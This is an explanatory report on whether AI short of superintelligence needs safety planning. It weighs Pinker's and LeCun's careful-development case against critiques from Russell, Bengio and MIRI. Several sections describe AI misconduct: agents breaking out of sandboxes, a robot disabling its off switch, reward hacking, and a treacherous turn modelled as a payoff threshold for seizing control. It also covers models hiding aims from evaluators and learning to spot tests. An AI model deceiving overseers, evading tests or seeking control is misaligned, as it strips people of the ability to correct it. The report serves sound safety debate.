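# Does AI Short of Superintelligence Need Safety Planning? Careful Development and the Risk of Machine Dominance

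## The question and the terms it turns on

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether through accident, through misuse or because machines act against the wishes of the people who run them. The best-known writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task that matters. No public system has reached that level, which raises the question of whether less capable AI needs special precautions. A common answer is the careful-development argument, which claims that incremental design, testing and common sense will keep people from building or releasing dangerous AI. On this view, engineers notice when something goes wrong during development and would be unlikely to release a machine that could escape their control or rule them.

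The argument mixes two separate questions. The first is whether AI short of superintelligence needs safety planning, which means deciding in advance what risks to test for, what limits to set, who may stop a system and what to do if control fails. The second is whether careful development can rule out machines that improve faster than anyone can follow, or that come to dominate people. Either answer to the first question is consistent with either answer to the second.

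A hospital may want an AI system to adjust patients' drug doses. Its head of safety may feel sure that no competent company will ever ship a machine that takes over the world, but still insist on dose limits, a named doctor who can switch the system off and a drill for the day it fails, because a wrong dose can kill a patient without any takeover. A software engineer may share that confidence but think the drill a waste of time, because people fix faults as they turn up in testing. Someone who expects AI systems to behave well in tests and badly afterwards will want the planning because careful development may fail. A fatalist may also doubt that careful development will work, but see no use in planning because they think the danger will come only with superintelligence, built to designs that nobody can now foresee, and that rules for today's systems will not carry over to it. The fatalist's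 position is the most fragile, since it fails if lesser systems can do serious harm.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes a position close to that of the head of safety. It finds only weak plausibility for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but concludes that, as models grow more autonomous, institutions should keep monitoring the component abilities that would make such scenarios possible. The confident engineer says that care is enough, but if "care" already includes fixed limits and a plan for failure, the engineer is also claiming that planning is necessary.

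### Levels of capability

This report distinguishes four levels of AI. A narrow tool does one kind of task, such as playing chess. An agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Today's leading systems work this way. Human-level AI could do roughly any task a skilled person could do from a computer. Superintelligence would be far more capable than human-level AI.

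Other writers define these terms slightly differently. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries. Song and colleagues define "artificial general intelligence" as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, including most remote work of economic value, and superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. "Most" sets a lower threshold for general intelligence than "roughly any", and "any" sets a higher one for superintelligence than "nearly every", so the same machine could meet one author's definition and fail another's. They warn that definitions in the field are not equivalent and do not claim that theirs are better.

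Stricter definitions would not remove the difficulty, because AI ability is uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it "jagged" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to guide. They describe systems that write code and answer expert-level science questions, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. In people these skills tend to come together, so an employer can infer the easy ones from the hard ones, but that inference fails with AI. A system will pass the human level in different skills at different times, and by the time its weakest skill is as good as a person's, its strongest may be far better. Anyone who postpones planning until AI is "human-level" is therefore waiting for the weakest skill to catch up, while the harm may come from one of the strongest,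 such as breaking into computers.

By December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. No public model can yet do everything a skilled person does from a computer, so current systems fall short of human-level AI overall, though they far exceed human ability in some areas. Progress is still fast.

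How much a given level of ability matters also depends on what surrounds it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relation as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. The two authors admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. A widening gap between the two quantities doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare. The formula highlights that a machine can become hard to control without surpassing humans across the board, if people deploy it widely or connect it to important decisions.

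"Superintelligence" now has an official meaning in the United States that is far less demanding than the older sense still used in the debate over AI safety. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", and agencies have been mixing the two terms since. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, so a program that recommends films would qualify. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley, points out that the order changes the name but not the legal scope, though it also tells the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory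 definition.

### Control, dominance and planning

Machine dominance is a lasting state in which AI systems, not people, decide what happens to humanity. It need not involve violence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a closely related outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may remain alive and prosperous. They distinguish this from extinction and irreversible collapse, and they insist that proof of severe disruption is not proof of any permanent outcome. Evidence that AI can do great damage may therefore be ample reason to plan, yet fall well short of showing that machines could rule.

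Loss of control is the wider term, covering any case of AI systems acting outside human control, from a brief and local episode to a general and permanent one. It includes an agent wiping a company's records before anyone can stop it, and the incidents of 2026 in which agents under test broke into outside companies' computers. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for scenarios in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their version because it confines emergency planning to catastrophes. An episode that engineers end within days does not meet the narrow definition, so people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

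Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a well-known failure involving a program that was meant to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points scored during the race, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. Misalignment is more dangerous when it leads to power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that people did not intend an AI to have. The usual argument for expecting power-seeking does not assume that the machine is malicious. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it by buying research assistants and computing time, and money would also help with a great many other goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith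 uses the term "vulnerability condition" for a state in which safety depends on AIs not choosing to seek power, on active limits to what they can do, or on both.

Safety planning already exists in a modest form. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" that complicates the case for planning. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Much of the disagreement over AI short of superintelligence concerns which mistake would be worse.

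### Where the worry comes from

People feared that machines would rule them before computers existed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined machines conquering mankind. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, as saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described how this could happen.

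In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book of the early 1950s, Wiener warned that a machine that learns from experience and makes decisions based on what it learns need not make the choices people would have made, or would accept. At the time, he thought machines were far too crude to seize power themselves. He saw the danger in rulers who might use them to control everyone else.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. A working off switch is then no help, because nobody knows in time that they ought to use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener held that this can happen "even when machines do not in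 any way transcend man's intelligence", so one of the first careful statements of the problem was about AI short of superintelligence.

Wiener's evidence was weaker than his argument. He pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, and concluded that they had escaped their maker's completely effective control. But losing a game to a program does not mean losing control of it. Wiener's other reason for concern does not depend on this example. People want a machine to be intelligent, so that it can help them, and also subservient, but he doubted that a machine could be completely both. He wrote that as machines improved, the "dominance of the machine" that Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

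Runaway improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, speeding up faster than people can follow or correct. The classic source for the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His conclusion requires each round of improvement to make the next one possible reasonably quickly, which the definition does not guarantee.

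Good is an unlikely forerunner of the literature warning about AI, because he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He declined to guess what principles the later machines designed by ultraintelligent machines would follow. Fatalists who see no point in planning also start from the premise that we don't know those principles.

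In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on machines with greater general intelligence. Humans' one advantage is that they move first. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that a machine or its owners might gain, large enough to achieve complete world domination.

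A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the bar depends on the era, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online discussion of Bostrom's idea. One participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent, since a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires. Others replied that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise in its productivity. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless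 change was very rapid.

### The main positions

A decisive lead is only one way for machines to become powerful. Bales and colleagues list three: AI systems might be far more able than people, they might be very numerous, or people might hand them power because the systems are useful. Only the first requires superintelligence, so showing that superintelligence is distant would not end the debate.

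Defenders of careful development argue that people decide what form their machines take, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid disaster. Their critics reply that dangerous behaviour may stay hidden until after release, so even honest and competent developers can fail. Some writers argue that machines no cleverer than people could take over if there were enough of them, since software is easy to copy and the copies might cooperate. Others expect people to lose control without any seizure of power, through a long series of sensible-looking decisions to let machines decide, until they can no longer take control back. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to spread through the economy slowly enough for laws, firms and habits to adapt, as they did to electricity.

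## The case that careful development is enough

The best-known defenders of the careful-development argument are Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Both accept that AI can do harm, but they deny that people will accidentally build a machine that dominates them, because they expect ordinary engineering practice to prevent it.

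### Pinker: intelligence without ambition

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive process, put those wants into the same brains that reason, but a machine has no such history. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point that year in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, writing that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

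The animals are good evidence that a clever creature need not be ambitious. But they don't settle whether power would help a machine reach a different kind of goal, as it would help the theorem-proving system in the previous section.

Pinker also doubts that a machine could become all-powerful quickly. He argues that people and computers have many separate skills, each dependent on knowledge of its own field, rather than a single ability that solves any problem if there is enough of it. They gain that knowledge by testing explanations against the world, which takes time no matter how fast the computer is. For example, a faster chip would not make a year-long drug trial finish in a week.

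Pinker's claim that AI worked only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was needed is out of date, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Rapid progress in mathematics is still compatible with slow progress in medicine, since a proof can be checked without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world. But writing software to break into computers also gives quick feedback, and it is dangerous.

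Pinker argues that even a machine that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human help. It would need processors, power supplies and robots, and people would have to give it control of much of the engineered world. He grants that anyone can imagine a Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, controls everything, never switches off and resists tampering. His answer is "Don't build one." This is sound advice for builders who know what they are building, but predicting that no one will build such a machine assumes that every capable builder will recognize the danger and hold back, including those racing a competitor.

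Pinker's most quoted argument is about machines that do harm by taking an order too literally. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make paper clips might turn everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they assume designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but unable to understand what its owners meant. He says that weighing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intention are part of intelligence.

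Pinker's point about the designers is stronger than his point about the machine, since no serious company would knowingly release an untested machine of that kind. The point about the machine is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are separate, a system could understand perfectly well what its owners meant and still pursue something else, because its goals determine whether it uses that understanding to comply.

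Pinker's historical evidence is the safety record of rich countries, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers who studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and design changes. He sees this as an example of what Wiener called feedback, in which a system senses its errors and corrects them. This is impressive evidence that societies learn, but they learned from accidents that had already killed people, and much of what they learned became rules. The record therefore supports safety planning at least as well as it supports relying on good sense.

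Pinker added, "to state the obvious", that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab" or enslaving its programmers. In 2019 this was weak evidence of safety, because the programs he was describing sorted images or played games and could not have taken over anything. It is more useful as a claim to test against later evidence. Agents now run commands on real computers, and an agent that gained control of its developer's machines without permission would count against his claim, even if it did not aim to rule anyone.

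Pinker continued to make this case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), a reply to a blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. In the letter's subtitle, he grants that "The dangers of AI are real" but warns that doomerism may be counterproductive. In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he distinguished AI safety from AI doom. His position is compatible with that of the hospital's head of safety, who plans for faults without expecting a takeover.

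### LeCun: build it like a jet engine

LeCun reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes him as writing that robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes", which he compares to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aircraft. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he imagined someone in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet and send it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard. He said nobody would do that, and nobody will switch on an untested superintelligence either. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but making a reliable one takes rare expertise and decades of refinement. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and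 error behind today's aviation safety. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a forum post, quotes him as accepting that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, "but will not wipe out humanity".

In the same passage he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had a workable design. That may be fair for superintelligence, but a closer comparison for AI short of superintelligence would be the aircraft people were already flying in 1920, whose safety it was reasonable to worry about.

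LeCun also proposes a way to make capable machines safe. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, describes the planning half of the proposal. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, produces its answer one piece at a time. LeCun wants a machine that searches for an answer instead. The central part of this machine is a "world model", which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. To keep prediction manageable, the model uses an abstract description that omits unpredictable detail, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Given a target, the machine looks for a series of actions that the model predicts will reach it.

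The safety half appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript of a public interview. The machine has an objective and a set of guardrails, and by construction it can do nothing except pursue the objective within the guardrails. Put together, the two halves amount to a standard problem in constrained optimization:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

choose a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimize C(s(T)), subject to g(s(t), a(t)) ≤ 0 at every step

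Here s is the state of the world, a is an action, f is the world model, and T is the number of steps in the plan. C measures how far the final state is from the target, and g is a guardrail, which a plan breaks if g rises above zero. Suppose a hospital robot has to take a tray to a bedside without coming within half a metre of a patient. If the shortest route runs through a crowded bay and would bring the robot too close to someone, the search rejects it and picks a longer one. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, only makes bad outputs less likely.

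The design offers real protection, but how much depends on the world model f and the guardrail g. The robot checks its guardrail against predicted states, so if the world model fails to foresee that a patient will step into the corridor, the plan passes the check and the robot hits the patient. The guardrail must also capture what people care about. A rule about distance, for example, won't stop the robot from blocking a fire exit. LeCun told his interviewer in 2025 that designing objectives and guardrails that rule out dangerous conduct is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it feasible. He told TIME that it is like writing laws for people. But lawmakers can rely on most citizens not to search systematically for loopholes, whereas this machine chooses its actions by systematic search.

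LeCun's strongest guarantee, safety by design, applies to machines that do not yet exist. He said in the *Daedalus* conversation that advanced machine intelligence still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. The agents that companies sell today are built around language models, and he called the objective that a prompt gives such a model "a very weak specification". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are safe by design and "not by fine-tuning". Yet in Seoul in October 2026 he offered fine-tuning as the safeguard for current models, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

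In the *Daedalus* conversation, he expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, like a staff of diligent research assistants. Some systems may be better scientists than the people directing them, but "we will still be their boss". He bases this on what people want from their tools. That explains why people would try to stay in charge, but whether they could depends on the guardrails.

### The argument in six steps

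Pinker and LeCun differ in emphasis, but their reasoning fits together as a single argument:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, so a machine's aims depend on what its makers put into it.
2. AI improves gradually, so faults appear in weak systems before strong ones.
3. Developers test systems before release and will notice dangerous faults.
4. Developers can correct the faults they notice, and will do so.
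5. Faults that slip through will do limited harm, from which people can learn.
6. A machine cannot gain great power unless people give it the means, and they can refuse.

Therefore careful development will keep dominating machines from being built or released.

The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because its steps back each other up. If testing misses a fault, the harm should be small enough to learn from, and if a machine acquires a bad aim, people can still deny it the means to act. Its weakness is the word "will" in steps 3 and 4, because whether developers will prevent a disaster depends on how companies behave as well as on what engineering makes possible.

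LeCun's comments on the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test broke into outside systems, illustrate the difference. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right. But he also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and if so, some of the world's leading developers are not careful in the way his argument requires. He added that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. That supports step 1, because it explains the break-ins without assuming that the agents craved power, but it also means that a machine can cause trouble without such a craving.

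### The exchange of 2019

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been making that last point for years. When LeCun posted the *Terminator* article on Facebook in 2019, Russell replied, and Zador and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, such as survival and power.

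Russell described a robot with no hatred and no survival instinct, whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Let R be the value of the coffee and p the chance that the human does so. The robot's expected reward is (1 − p)R if it leaves the human alone and R if it presses the button. Pressing is better by pR, which is above zero however small p is, so the robot presses the button.

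LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Both replies amount to adding a penalty, c, for pressing the button. The robot now presses only if pR is greater than c, so a large enough c keeps the human safe. Russell's mathematics is correct for the robot he described, and LeCun is right that this particular robot is easy to fix.

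The dispute then turned to harms that nobody thought to include. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun replied in effect that the list need not be complete from the start, because designers can add to it when problems appear. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell used the same example against him, since the sort of company that was supposed to know better had given the wrong objective to a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because people had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

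I'd be wrong to pick a winner from that example alone.

Facebook chose a harmful objective, as Russell said, and then changed course, as LeCun said. It could change course because it still controlled the platform and the damage was survivable. The example therefore supports careful development only where step 5 holds.

LeCun also argued that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He said a second machine built solely to stop a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. He suggested using equally powerful AI to set the objectives of other AI, as in systems where one neural network judges another's output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge goes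 wrong.

Bengio thought the two sides might simply differ over acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, because humanity was at stake. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI, and said "we don't even need superintelligent AIs" for that to happen.

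By the end, the participants agreed on a good deal. Zador accepted that aligning machines with human values is important and unsolved. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change. He said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective nobody can modify. He also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, which was a reasonable ground for patience in 2019 but no longer is. In the later *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, turntrout complained that the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best strategy, or one that it learns.

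### What driverless cars can and cannot teach

Driverless cars are a fairer test of the engineering comparison than jets, because they are AI systems that act in the physical world and can kill. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, a simpler system, with cutting frontal collisions in Europe by 40 percent.

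Faults still occur. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. The company has also issued several software recalls.

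Defenders of careful development can fairly claim this episode as a success, since people found the faults and restricted the cars before a disaster. Three conditions made that possible. A car that goes wrong can hurt only the people near it. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, which produces enough crashes and near misses to compare with human driving. And a regulator had the power to take the cars off one kind of road without the company's agreement.

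Repeated trials carry over best to other AI, because developers can run an agent millions of times and study its mistakes. But trials measure common faults much better than rare ones, and a low average injury rate is weak evidence about the chance of a single enormous loss. A much lower injury rate is excellent news if the worst case is a crash, since developers can apply the lesson to a later model. They could not do that after a permanent loss of control.

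A car failure does limited harm, but the same is true of AI only in some uses. It is true of a system that adjusts drug doses on one ward, with a hard cap on each dose. An agent with internet access, however, can reach computers its developers don't know about, and thousands of copies may share the same fault. People can limit the harm by restricting what agents may reach, but somebody has to decide on those restrictions beforehand.

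The regulator is the least certain of the three. In the 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic told LeCun that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has hardly any rules. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems already need testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because they pose little risk of major harm. That exemption is sensible for a chatbot that only talks, but much less reassuring for an agent that acts. In Seoul the following year, LeCun made the condition explicit, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards.

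Recalls are a further problem for LeCun in particular, because he strongly advocates open-source AI. He considers it safer because more people can inspect it and fix its bugs. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies the way Waymo can update or ground its whole fleet.

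## The case that careful development is not enough

Most people who reject the careful-development argument accept that AI developers are clever and want to avoid disaster. They doubt that care will work as it does in other industries, where engineers can inspect what they build, trust their test results, survive their failures and hold back a product that isn't ready. Critics argue separately that each of these conditions fails for advanced AI, so someone can reject one argument and still accept the rest.

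The most pessimistic critics are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### Trained, not designed

An engineer inspecting a turbine knows what each blade is for, because somebody designed it. Nobody designs the inner workings of a modern AI system in that way. Developers choose the general layout of a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a score called the loss, L, which is high when the network's output is bad. A computer then nudges each weight, w, in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text:

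w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that nobody can look at 500 billion weights and work out what behaviour they produce. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, describes such systems as "grown". It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, as saying that people designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution".

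The loss depends only on what a network does. If the graders catch every lie, a network that answers honestly because it aims at honesty has the same loss as one that answers honestly because it aims at high marks. MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal for a machine ("outer alignment") from getting any chosen goal into it ("inner alignment"), and considers the second problem more fundamental. Its main evidence is an analogy with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food.

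Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer to oversee it, pause it to check progress, try clever test cases and make changes. AI developers do all of this. This is a good reply, but pausing to check helps only if the checks can reveal that the AI has the wrong aim.

Some researchers try to check directly by studying what the weights do, a field called interpretability. MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, as calling it "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from the field's progress that researchers have the problem under control. He said this in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the field today. MIRI makes two other points that have held up better. A network has no separate part for bad behaviour that developers could watch or remove, because the planning ability that makes a machine useful could also make it dangerous. And if developers reject every version whose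 reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see.

Still, doctors prescribed many drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because patients got better. So not knowing how an AI system works inside is not enough to show that careful development will fail. It must also be true that training gives systems aims that differ in important ways from the intended ones, and that testing their behaviour cannot make up for being unable to inspect them.

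### Good behaviour that does not last

Bostrom explained in 2014 why such tests might mislead. In a passage of *Superintelligence*, reprinted on a university website as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years of gradual automation with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing or a military drone firing on civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, find that it behaves cooperatively, and release it, with fatal results.

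Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims without warning once it is strong enough. Waymo's low injury rate would be as consistent with the cooperative stage of that scenario as with LeCun's account of how engineering makes machines safe.

A simple calculation shows how the turn could come without warning. Take a system whose aims conflict with those of its developers. Let C be the value, by its own aims, of continuing to cooperate, T the value of a successful bid for control, F the value of a failed one, and q the chance of success. A bid is worth making when

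qT + (1 − q)F > C, or equivalently q > (C − F)/(T − F)

If C is 10, T is 100 and F is 0, the threshold is 10 percent. The system behaves perfectly whether its chance of success is 1 percent or 9 percent. A developer who plotted its conduct against its abilities would see a flat line until the threshold. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* makes the same point by comparing a sandbox test to judging how a child will behave at college from how the child behaves at home, where the parents are watching.

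An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned one. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so it does both. Once it is capable enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has stayed the same, and it hid nothing before it gained this new option.

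Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes a milder version that could affect much weaker systems. Developers give an AI a goal, G, and an approximate statement, S, of what it must not do. S works as intended when G is easy to achieve under every reasonable reading of S, but when G is hard, the search for a solution tends to find readings that satisfy the letter of S and defeat its purpose, as a company's lawyers might. The same rules can therefore work on easy test tasks and fail on difficult real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by testing on harder tasks, so they have good reason to decide in advance what those tasks should be.

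Deliberate deception requires far more of a machine, which must have lasting aims that conflict with its developers', distinguish a test from a real opportunity, and hide those aims consistently. The best reply to this concern is that a system would attempt deception badly before it could do it well, and developers would catch it. MIRI concedes that the first systems to try are poor at it. It cites an Anthropic experiment from January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions during training hid them from evaluators but reasoned incompetently about when to lie. The experiment shows that a model can keep an aim hidden through testing, but because the researchers planted the instructions, it gives little evidence of how often such an aim would arise by accident.

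MIRI fears that people who see such clumsy attempts will conclude that there is nothing to worry about. A careful developer could avoid this mistake by treating the attempt as a warning. Developers can also give an AI fake opportunities to seize power and see whether it takes them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this trains and tests only systems "dumb enough to be fooled". They may be right about superintelligence, but the tests are still useful for weaker AI because they can catch the systems that are fooled.

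It is uncertain how long such tests will work. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when evaluators are testing them. Evaluators must then guess how a model that can recognize a test would behave outside it. This ability is one of the conditions for a treacherous turn, but it does not show that the models have hidden aims.

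### One critical try

Aircraft became safe because people survived the industry's mistakes and learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers could not learn this way with superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, they divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers have to make AI safe using experience from the first period, but their methods must work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody alive to correct it. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

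The supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone could test whether their co-worker Bob would abuse absolute power by first making him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do if he commanded an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use an example from physics. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a thousand settings, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. A small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few advance hints. A regulator who forbade the flight because of that discrepancy would have been right, though the scientists would have found the decision absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as with some space probes, but only with tested tools and strong theories, which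 AI researchers lack.

Pinker would reply that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to let it kill them. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give four examples of brilliant people who harmed or may have harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Isaac Newton got mercury poisoning while researching alchemy. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with lead he insisted was safe. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, produced findings that others used to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers.

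Of these four hazards, only Valier's rocket engine plainly killed the man who worked with it, and Fisher's smoking may have had nothing to do with his death. The examples show that intelligence is poor protection against wishful thinking, but Valier's also supports the other side, because his apprentice developed better safety precautions after the explosion that killed him. The critics' argument works only if an AI failure would be so large that no one is left to learn from it, and if experience with weaker systems is a poor guide to preventing it.

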